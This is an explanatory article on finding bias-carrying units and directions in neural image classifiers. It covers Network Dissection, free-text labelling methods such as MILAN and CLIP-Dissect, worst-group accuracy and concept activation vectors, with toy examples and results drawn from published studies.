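# Finding bias-carrying units in neural networks with Network Dissection and concept activation vectors

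## What it means for part of a network to carry a bias

Network Dissection and concept activation vectors relate the inside of a trained neural network to concepts that people can name. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, looks for a visual concept, such as "grass" or "wheel", that matches what each unit in an image network responds to. With concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a person supplies examples of a concept, and a simple classifier finds the direction in one layer that separates those examples from others. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, value these and other concept-based methods partly because explanations in human terms can expose correlations that a network should not have learned.

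Auditors, who examine models for faults, use Network Dissection and concept activation vectors in the hope that a bias sits in parts of the network they can find, change and check. Sometimes it does. To tell when, they need a fairly exact idea of what it means for part of a network to carry a bias.

### Units, activations and directions

An image classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer below, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers upward. Each layer is made up of units, and a unit's activation is its output for a given image. In a convolutional network, a common type for images, a unit is a channel and its activation is a small map of numbers, one for each region of the image, so an auditor can see where the unit responded. The top layer is the prediction layer. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics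 in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes this layer as giving each feature in the last hidden layer a weight, then adding up the weighted features to get an output.

Take a toy classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds and has only three units in its last hidden layer. (Real networks have hundreds or thousands.) Unit A responds to webbed feet and long bills, unit B to open water, unit C to trees. The prediction layer computes

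waterbird score = A + 2B − 2C

and answers "waterbird" when the score is above 1.

| Image | A | B | C | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | waterbird |
| Duck in a forest | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | landbird (wrong) |
| Sparrow in a forest | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 | landbird |
| Sparrow by a lake | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | waterbird (wrong) |

Setting unit B to zero for every image, a simple case of ablation, corrects the answer for the sparrow by the lake by lowering its score to 0. The duck in the forest still scores −1, because unit C still pushes it towards "landbird". The difference B − C carries the background, since it equals 2 for any lake and −2 for any forest, whatever the bird. This difference is a weighted combination of the three units, with weights given by the vector (0, 1, −1), and such a combination is called a direction. If the auditor removes the whole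 direction, so that B − C is always 0, the score reduces to A and all four answers are right. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other unit.

Real units rarely respond to just one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes units that respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection between them. The usual explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts must share units. Looking for concepts in directions instead of single units avoids some of this problem, though Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. A component is any part of a network that can be tested on its own, such as a unit or a direction.

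### Spurious correlations and social bias

The toy classifier has learned a spurious correlation. Its training pictures mostly showed waterbirds on water, so water predicted the label, although standing near water is not part of what makes a bird a waterbird. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This condition also covers legitimate evidence, so a person still has to judge whether the attribute is part of the label's meaning. *UNMASK* also separates the attributes that correlate with the label in the data from the subset that the trained model relies on. An auditor who studies only the training data can identify candidates for that subset but can't tell which ones the model uses.

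In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe two real cases: a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital. They also complain, with some justification, that separate research communities study this problem under different names, such as "shortcut learning" and "the Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by picking up cues unrelated to the sums.

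In a social bias, the attribute is protected, meaning that it is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which the decision should not depend. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their online biographies. They then removed first names and swapped gendered words, such as "she" and "he", leaving everything else unchanged. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used a list of the words present, and for 12.2% when it used averaged word vectors.

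The same tools work for both problems because the network does the same arithmetic in each case. An auditor can collect examples with and without water, or with and without female pronouns, and look for a component whose activation differs between them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) treats gender the same way. When a set of face photographs contains few blond men, "male" becomes evidence against "blond". The paper also reports that foundation models, which are very large models trained on vast and varied datasets, remain vulnerable to such cues, so scale alone has not solved the problem.

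The two problems differ in how we judge them. Misclassifying a duck doesn't wrong anyone. And while a lake is never part of being a duck, a patient's sex may be real evidence for a diagnosis, so we can't decide whether a model should ignore it just by measuring the network.

Three datasets serve as test beds for most of the methods that follow. For Waterbirds, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrity faces, which Sagawa and colleagues use for the task of telling blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Bias in Bios, by De-Arteaga and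 colleagues, contains 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, with each person's gender inferred from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which states the occupation.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy tends to hide these failures because the unusual cases make up a small share of the test set. Suppose a test set has 100 images, of which 95 show a bird on its usual background and 5 show a waterbird on land. A classifier that gets all 95 usual cases and 1 of the 5 unusual ones right has an overall accuracy of 96%, but an accuracy of 20% on waterbirds on land.

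The second kind of figure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group of the test set, where each group is one combination of class and attribute. Two classes and two backgrounds, for example, make four groups. When Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks in the usual way, they got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, so it did not reveal the problem. An ordinary held-out sample may not show it clearly either, because it usually contains the same correlation as the training data, as Delzer and Bender point out.

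A practical weakness of the measure is that the worst group is often tiny. In a group of 5 images, one lucky guess adds 20 percentage points. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026), which still uses Waterbirds and CelebA, notes that the CelebA test split contains 180 blond men and 9,767 women who are not blond. Errors on the blond men barely affect overall accuracy. They do affect worst-group accuracy, but that figure is based on only 180 people. The measure also covers only the groups that somebody thought to define.

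For Bias in Bios, the more natural measure is the gap in true positive rates, which is the difference between the shares of men and women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies. For surgeons, the word-list classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues correctly identified 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made the profession's gender imbalance worse.

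### Tracking, use and harm

Suppose an auditor finds something like unit B in a real network. The auditor could make three claims about it, which people often confuse. The first is that the component tracks the attribute, meaning that its activation varies with the attribute closely enough to infer the attribute from it. The second, stronger claim is that the model uses the component, so that changing it changes predictions. The third is that this use does harm by making predictions worse or less fair for some group. For an audit, a component carries a bias if it tracks a protected or spurious attribute and that attribute changes predictions through it. Whether the change does harm is a separate finding.

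Networks often track properties they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. They froze the models and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell the tense of new sentences. The probe was right 82.8% of the time for one network, and 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the network started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, a similar probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above the 50% expected from guessing.

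Glocker and colleagues use a drawing of coloured shapes to explain how this can happen. If two features x₁ and x₂ describe each item, with colour depending on x₁ + x₂ and shape on x₁ − x₂, a network that has learned to sort by colour needs both features. Anyone who fits new weights to those features can recover shape perfectly, even though the colour classifier ignores shape.

The best current measurements come from chest X-rays. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six frozen networks for 24 patient attributes. It reports results as AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A probe could read a patient's sex from the last-layer activations with an AUROC of 0.942. The researchers then subtracted from the activations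 whatever a linear regression could predict from sex and retrained the classifier that detects disease. Its AUROC fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop for any attribute. How well a probe can read an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how much the network uses it, at least linearly. After the subtraction, a small nonlinear network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97, so these results don't rule out nonlinear use.

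The difference between tracking a feature and using it can also help the auditor. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that networks trained on Waterbirds rely on the background but still learn the birds' features almost as well as networks trained without the correlation. Much of the problem is in the final weights, as in the toy classifier, where unit A was already sound.

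A model can also use an attribute without doing harm. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, and Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, warn that removing such information may make diagnosis worse. But relying on a patient's sex can also lead a model to miss breast cancer in a man. They propose calling an effect of the attribute a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means. In a milder example from Bias in Bios, one classifier gave attention weight to the word "women" even in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well, though attention weights are only indirect evidence that a model uses a word.

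How much harm results from a network encoding age depends heavily on the training data. Brown and colleagues trained some networks to detect fluid around the lungs using X-rays chosen so that patients with the condition were about eleven years older on average than those without it. They trained others on X-rays without that age difference. They then compared networks that encoded age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of a patient's age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

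Harm can also come from outside the suspected component. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-condition model that strongly encoded age and was much worse at recognising acne in older patients. Making the model encode age more or less strongly had no systematic effect on the disparity, although a small effect remains possible (p = 0.07). Kim and colleagues found that AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. Removing race from the activations lowered AUROC by 0.0015 and barely changed the gap.

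*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a 2024 study of X-ray, eye and skin models, argues that encoding age, race and sex does lead to fairness gaps. Brown and colleagues also found that, in a detector of enlarged hearts, unfairness rose with how strongly the network tracked race. These results may conflict less than they appear to with those of Kim and colleagues, who deleted a linear trace from finished networks. Brown and colleagues retrained the networks to track race more or less, which can alter far more than one direction. An auditor has to run the test on the model being audited rather than rely on results from another.

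### The order of an audit

The work starts with naming the attribute and collecting a probe dataset of examples that define it. The attribute can be approximate. When Sagawa and colleagues gave their training method "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes instead of gender, it still reached 78.9% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. It reached 86.7% with gender, and a comparable network without the method reached 37.8%. Getting labels is harder. Delzer and Bender found that many correction methods depend on knowing each example's group, which people rarely know in practice.

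Next the auditor locates components that track the attribute, using Network Dissection to find single units or a concept activation vector to find a direction. Locating a component establishes only that it correlates with the attribute. Barez and colleagues say that concept-based methods in general show only correlation unless they are combined with an intervention.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out a sensible standard for testing whether a language model uses the information it contains, following earlier work by Elazar and colleagues. The auditor confirms that the information is present, removes it, and checks whether the model's performance drops. The auditor then compares any drop with the one caused by removing an equal amount of random information, and checks that putting the original information back restores performance.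 Without the random comparison, a drop may show only that removing any information harms the model.

If the component passes, the auditor corrects the model by suppressing the component or retraining some of the weights, then checks the result on data not used in the earlier steps. The check covers overall accuracy and either worst-group accuracy or the gap between groups. The auditor should also try again to read the attribute from the corrected network, using a stronger probe than the one used to find it.

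## Labelling single units with Network Dissection

Unlike the three units of the toy bird classifier, the units of a real network don't come with descriptions. Researchers used to name units by looking at the images that activated them most, which is slow and subjective. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this by treating every unit as a possible detector of every concept on a long list, then naming each unit after the concept it detected best.

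### The algorithm

The list comes from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing image collections. Most of the images have pixel-level labels for objects, parts and materials. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

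| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average number of example images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. The table's rows add up to 1,376, presumably because some words appear under more than one heading.

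For each unit k, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the network and record the unit's activation map. In a late layer this map is coarse, perhaps 13 by 13 numbers for an image of 50,000 pixels.
2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Each unit has its own threshold, so it doesn't matter that some units produce larger numbers than others.
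3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Turn the enlarged map into a binary mask M(x), with 1 wherever the activation reaches T and 0 everywhere else.
5. Compare this mask with the labelled mask L(x) of each concept c, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

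The bars count pixels, and the sums run over images. The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they never overlap. The sums leave out images that have no label of the same kind as the concept, because texture labels alone, for example, can't show whether the unit has detected a lamp.

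If a unit's highest IoU with any concept is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of that concept and takes its name. Otherwise it gets no label. To describe a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its "unique detectors", meaning the different concepts that at least one of its units detects. The method needs no training or gradients, so anyone who can run the network and read its activations can use it.

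### Why a score of 0.04 can count as a match

Suppose a concept covers 10,000 pixels across the whole dataset, a unit's mask covers 5,000, and 1,000 pixels lie in both. The union is 10,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 = 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 14,000, or 0.071. This is well above the threshold, even though 80% of the unit's mask falls outside the concept and the mask misses 90% of the concept's pixels.

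The label "grass" probably suggests a much cleaner detector than this unit, but the unit does overlap with grass far more than chance would predict. If its 5,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has a million pixels, and grass covers 1% of them. A randomly scattered mask of 5,000 pixels would then overlap with grass on about 50 pixels. This unit overlaps on 1,000, twenty times as many.

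Scores are low largely because of the threshold, which makes the mask cover about 0.5% of all pixels whatever the unit responds to. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, the IoU is at most 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, reached when the mask lies wholly inside the concept. Concepts that cover at least 12.5% of the pixels, or less than 0.02%, can never score above 0.04. These limits are approximate because the sums leave out some images. A score of 0.08 is therefore close to the maximum for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, but weak for one that covers 0.5%. This is a problem for bias audits because spurious attributes are often backgrounds, which can cover a large share of the pixels.

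Bau and colleagues don't derive the 0.04 cut-off from anything. They report that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. The choice of cut-off therefore matters less for comparing networks than for deciding whether a particular unit detects water.

Chance also affects the scores. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score from a probe dataset can stray from the score the unit would get on all images of the same sort. For IoU, the margin of error is

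r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the acceptable probability of being wrong and n is the number of examples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. Images with neither add nothing to n, so a huge dataset is little help with a rare concept. An auditor who compares a unit with many concepts must also divide δ by the number of concepts. With 1,197 concepts, 1,000 relevant examples and a 5% risk of error, the margin comes to 0.073, which is larger than the cut-off itself. Bringing it down to 0.02 would take about 13,500 relevant examples. This is a worst-case guarantee for examples that simply do or do not contain the concept, and actual errors will usually be smaller. But Broden has only 38 images for the average scene, so a scene label needs a second look.

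### Human ratings and the rotation test

Bau and colleagues checked their labels against descriptions written by people. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. Crowd workers had written short phrases for its units after looking at the image patches that activated each one most. Other workers then confirmed the phrases for 194 of the 256 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer. For each of these units, raters looked at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them, without knowing whether it came from a person or from the algorithm. They accepted 71% of the Network Dissection labels and 91% of the human ones.

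The 71% excludes the quarter of the layer's units that people could not name. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the algorithm's labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has too few low-level colours and textures to describe what those units respond to. Zhou and colleagues found that 36 of the 57 nameable units in the first layer respond to colours, while 114 of the 194 in conv5 respond to objects. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on an object or scene should therefore begin with the late layers. Even there, the algorithm's label can differ from the human one. People described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but the algorithm labelled it "crosswalk".

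Earlier research had suggested that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, there would be no reason to dissect single units rather than combinations. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 units of conv5, which replaced them with 256 random mixtures of the originals. In the toy classifier, for example, a 45-degree rotation would replace units A and B with (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, both of which mix bills with water.

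A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If f(x) is the layer's output, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, the rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x), and g(Qᵀr) gives the same predictions as before. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Training had aligned concepts with single units much more often than chance would, although the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment.

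However, the comparison is with random directions. A direction chosen using labelled examples, such as B − C in the toy classifier, may match a concept better than any single unit.

### What a label leaves out

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) finds the overall story of Network Dissection impressive but its details weak. Even the best units that Bau and colleagues show have an IoU of no more than 0.3. In ResNet, which scored as the most interpretable type of network, only a small fraction of units pass an IoU of 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. Some of those concepts match many units, with up to 37 ResNet units matching "airplane".

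The threshold keeps scores down even for good detectors, which somewhat weakens his complaint about low scores. His other complaints are stronger. The airplane units suggest that an auditor might find one unit for a spurious attribute, switch it off and see almost no change, because dozens of other units still respond to the same attribute.

Concepts missing from the dataset are a more serious problem when looking for bias. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people would recognise but Broden lacks. The unit could also get a misleading label if something in Broden tends to appear in the same places. Yan and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that in fact responds to markings specific to one hospital. The label would reassure an auditor. To catch the error, someone would first have to suspect the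 markings, then collect X-rays that show them and outline them.

It also helps to check concepts below the top label, because a unit can pass the 0.04 IoU threshold for several concepts and the algorithm reports only the highest-scoring one. If a unit in a bird classifier scores 0.09 for "bird" and 0.08 for "water", its label will be "bird" and will omit water, the concept that matters for finding bias.

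As Freiesleben objects, Network Dissection never removes a unit to see whether predictions change, so a label shows at most that the unit tracks a concept.

### Faces and attributes without a location

Broden is of little use for auditing models that judge faces because its concepts are mostly things like lamps and roads. Replacing them with facial concepts solves only part of the problem. A mouth, a smile and lipstick occupy the same pixels, so a unit that responds to one will get similar IoU scores for all three. IoU can't be computed for apparent age, gender and skin tone because they have no particular location to mask.

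To deal with this, Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas built a "face dictionary" of 50 concepts in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection* (2022). Twelve are global: two apparent genders, four age bands, four ethnicities and two skin tones. The researchers acknowledge that these categories are cruder than reality. The other 38 concepts are local, such as "eyeglasses", "rosy cheeks" and movements of particular facial muscles. A program estimates where each local feature lies in a photograph and draws an ellipse around it to serve as the mask.

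For the global concepts, the method ignores location. It takes the unit's highest activation in each image, ranks the images from lowest to highest, and multiplies each image's activation by its rank. It averages these products within each group and converts the averages into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a unit's highest activations are 4 and 2 on two female faces, and 3 and 1 on two male faces. The ranks here equal the activations, so the female average is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10, the male average is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, and the female share is 10 / 15, or 0.67.

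Teotia and colleagues call a unit biased towards a group if its share exceeds 0.55 for attributes with two groups, or 0.30 for attributes with four. Both limits are only 0.05 above an even split. They chose lenient limits because the shares are rarely far from even. A unit they call biased may therefore have only a slight preference.

For local concepts, the method first uses ordinary Network Dissection to find the region of the face a unit responds to. It then scores the concepts in that region by activation and rank, as before, and multiplies each score by the concept's IoU. A unit can receive more than one label. For example, one unit in a gender classifier had a higher IoU for "5 o'clock shadow" (0.19) than for "rosy cheeks" (0.11), but its activations fitted "rosy cheeks" better.

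Teotia and colleagues applied Network Dissection to a network they had trained to recognise smiles. Most units in the layer they examined were biased towards one gender, although the task didn't involve gender. They checked the training data and found that 60% of the smiling faces were female. Audits should use dissection this way, to trace unexpected labels back to faults in the data. Teotia and colleagues also suggest that the network exploited the imbalance during training, but labels alone can't establish that.

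To test the method on known biases, the researchers trained gender classifiers on deliberately skewed data. In the first experiment, P% of the men and (100 − P)% of the women wore eyeglasses. The six datasets ranged from P = 50, where glasses were unrelated to gender, to P = 100, where they predicted it perfectly. The network trained at P = 100 had more than three times as many "eyeglasses" units as the one trained at P = 50, but the four networks in between had about as many as the balanced network. An auditor who counted only eyeglasses units would therefore have missed a strong correlation. The number of units that responded to the eye region in general was a better guide because it rose with P.

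The second experiment used greyscale photographs instead of glasses, and counted the units that preferred either colour or greyscale in four layers at different depths. In all four, the fully skewed network had clearly more of these units than the balanced one, though in three of the layers the number rose and fell at intermediate levels of skew. The deepest layer had by far the largest share at every level of skew, including P = 50. Some units will therefore look biased even when the training data are balanced, so a raw count means little without a similar network trained on balanced data for comparison.

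### Descriptions in free text

A dictionary can only find what someone has put into it. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, present MILAN, a system that writes its own description of each unit. They began by collecting examples of how people do this. For about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people each looked at the 15 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote down what the regions had in common. Two models learned from these 60,000 descriptions. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for the set of image regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

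log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term penalises phrases that would suit almost any unit. "Similar colours" is a likely description of many units, so the term lowers its score more than that of a phrase such as "grass near animals".

Hernandez and colleagues scored each method's labels by their text similarity to human descriptions. For an AlexNet trained on object photographs, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection scored 0.24. MILAN can make strange mistakes, such as describing one unit as "noodle dishes" after mistaking brass instruments for noodles.

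Hernandez and colleagues then used MILAN to audit 12 image classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces, to see whether they still had units for faces. Other researchers had trained these classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, after blurring the faces in it to protect people's privacy. Hernandez and colleagues had MILAN describe the same units in these classifiers and in models trained on the ordinary photographs. They then inspected by hand every unit whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". The ordinary models had 213 units selective for human faces, and the models trained on blurred faces had 142.

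Blurring removed only a third of the face units. Several of the remaining ones seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. This is worrying for anyone who relies on blurring to keep gender and ethnicity out of a model. It is still unclear whether the classifiers used these units to recognise objects.

In a second experiment, Hernandez and colleagues also changed the network. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with 1,000 images of each, and half of the images had the object's name written in the top-left corner. On the test images, the written name was random, so it was usually wrong. The classifier got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

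MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The researchers switched off each of these units individually and measured how much accuracy fell on images without misleading text. They then deleted the units in order, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on images with misleading text by 4.9 percentage points. Ranking and deleting units in the same way, but regardless of their descriptions, raised it by less than one point, so the labels did help.

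The gain recovers a little under half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. It is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers decided when to stop deleting by using misleading images, which an auditor often won't have. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points.

MILAN depends on many human descriptions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead, a model trained on pairs of images and captions that can score how well any text fits any image. The method first uses CLIP to score every probe image against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations, giving the most weight to images that activate the unit strongly. For example, it labels a unit "water" if the images that activate the unit are the ones that fit "water".

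CLIP-Dissect doesn't need anyone to outline concepts in images, so an auditor can add "woman" or "copyright tag" by typing it. It is also fast, labelling all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on the output layer, where the right label for each unit is the name of its class. With the same images and list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of 267 units correctly and Network Dissection 44%. For 500 hidden units, which have no known correct label, they judged 65.5% of the labels to be a good match.

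Labelling units with CLIP is convenient but can mislead audits of social bias, because CLIP determines which images count as examples of a word. If CLIP associates kitchens with women, a unit that responds to kitchens could be labelled "woman".

### How accurate the labels are

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that works for free-text labels and needs no human judges. An image generator draws pictures of whatever the label names, and the tester checks whether the unit responds to them more strongly than to ordinary photographs. The score is the AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random ordinary one. Correct labels for output units scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels scored a little under 0.5.

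For hidden units in six networks, the average AUC of CLIP-Dissect's labels ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. MILAN's ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, which is close to chance. Kopf and colleagues attribute this partly to vague descriptions, such as "white areas", that are hard for an image generator to draw. Labels were generally worse for lower layers than for higher ones. The comparison did not include Network Dissection.

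MILAN's poor performance is hard to reconcile with its success at finding text units. Perhaps written words are easier to describe than most things units respond to. A method can be better or worse at labelling the one concept an auditor cares about than it is on average.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate a problem with the tests themselves in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their example uses a unit that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

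| Label | Share of active images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure can't tell "pet" from "animal", and the second can't tell "pet" from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right answer.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks and applied them to 18 measures. In the first, they made a correct label too narrow by randomly deleting half of the places where it applied. In the second, they made it too broad by adding random places until it applied to twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score both times. Only five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and two others designed for rare categories. Most of the failures came from rare concepts, where a measure such as plain accuracy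 depends almost entirely on the many images unrelated to the unit.

Raters who look only at a unit's top images are in effect using the first measure in the table, which never fell when a label became too broad. The 2017 raters did this, so the 71% they accepted may include labels that were far too general. Both measures used in CoSy also failed, because they favour labels that are too narrow. Network Dissection's own IoU score passed, which makes it more trustworthy than the human study meant to confirm it.

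The results look much worse with a sounder measure. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across a whole set of images, including those that activated the unit only weakly. A perfect label would score 1. To make this affordable, they first used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to judge which images contained the concept.

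| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A correlation of 0.12 means the label accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the unit's activation. Even labels from the best method in the table, which picks them to fit the whole range of activations, account for less than 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, because both networks were trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, including many animal species that Broden lacks, and the vision transformer's units had no activation maps for it to use. Oikarinen and colleagues expect that Network Dissection might do better on lower layers or on networks trained to recognise places.

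They then had crowd workers judge the labels from five of the better methods, for 100 units in each network. The ranking was broadly the same, with Linear Explanations first at an average of 0.19 and CLIP-Dissect second at 0.16. Two newer methods that rely on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The newer methods tended to describe only the strongest activations, and the quality of their labels varied more from unit to unit.

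*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) uses a language model to suggest a label for a unit and an image generator to draw it. The language model then revises the label based on the unit's response, and the process repeats ten times. On average, about a quarter of the concepts it finds are missing from standard lists. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. In CoSy's test, LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95, higher than CLIP-Dissect and the other methods compared. But the correlations between its labels and the units' activations across images were between about 0.03 and 0.08. Images generated from a label can therefore activate a unit reliably even when the label describes little of what else activates it.

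For an auditor with a specific suspicion, these averages matter less than the score of one label on one unit, which is easy to measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends using images that weren't used to choose the label. In Waterbirds, the auditor could compare the unit's activation across images of all four combinations of bird and background. A unit that tracks water should respond about equally to landbirds and waterbirds on water, and to neither on land. If it responds to waterbirds on both backgrounds, it is tracking the bird, whatever its label.

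## Testing a layer for an attribute with concept activation vectors

In the toy bird classifier, unit B responded to water, unit C responded to trees, and the background as a whole corresponded to the direction B − C. Network Dissection would label B and C separately and miss this direction. An auditor can find it by computing a concept activation vector (CAV) from example images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured how a network's predictions respond to such a direction, and called the whole method Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

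### Finding the direction

Computing a CAV takes four steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of comparison examples, usually random images.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one layer. In a convolutional layer, string the activation maps out into one long list. A layer of 256 units with maps of 13 by 13 gives 43,264 numbers per image.
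3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "concept" if the total is above a cut-off.
4. Scale the list of weights to length 1. This is the CAV.

The classifier in step 3 separates the two sets with a flat boundary, which would be a straight line if the layer had only two units. The CAV is the vector at right angles to this boundary that points to the side with the concept examples.

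Testing with a CAV doesn't change the network, and the concept need not be among the network's labels or in its training data. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from a search engine for some concepts. Nobody has to outline the concept in the pictures, so CAVs suit attributes that have no particular location, such as gender or age.

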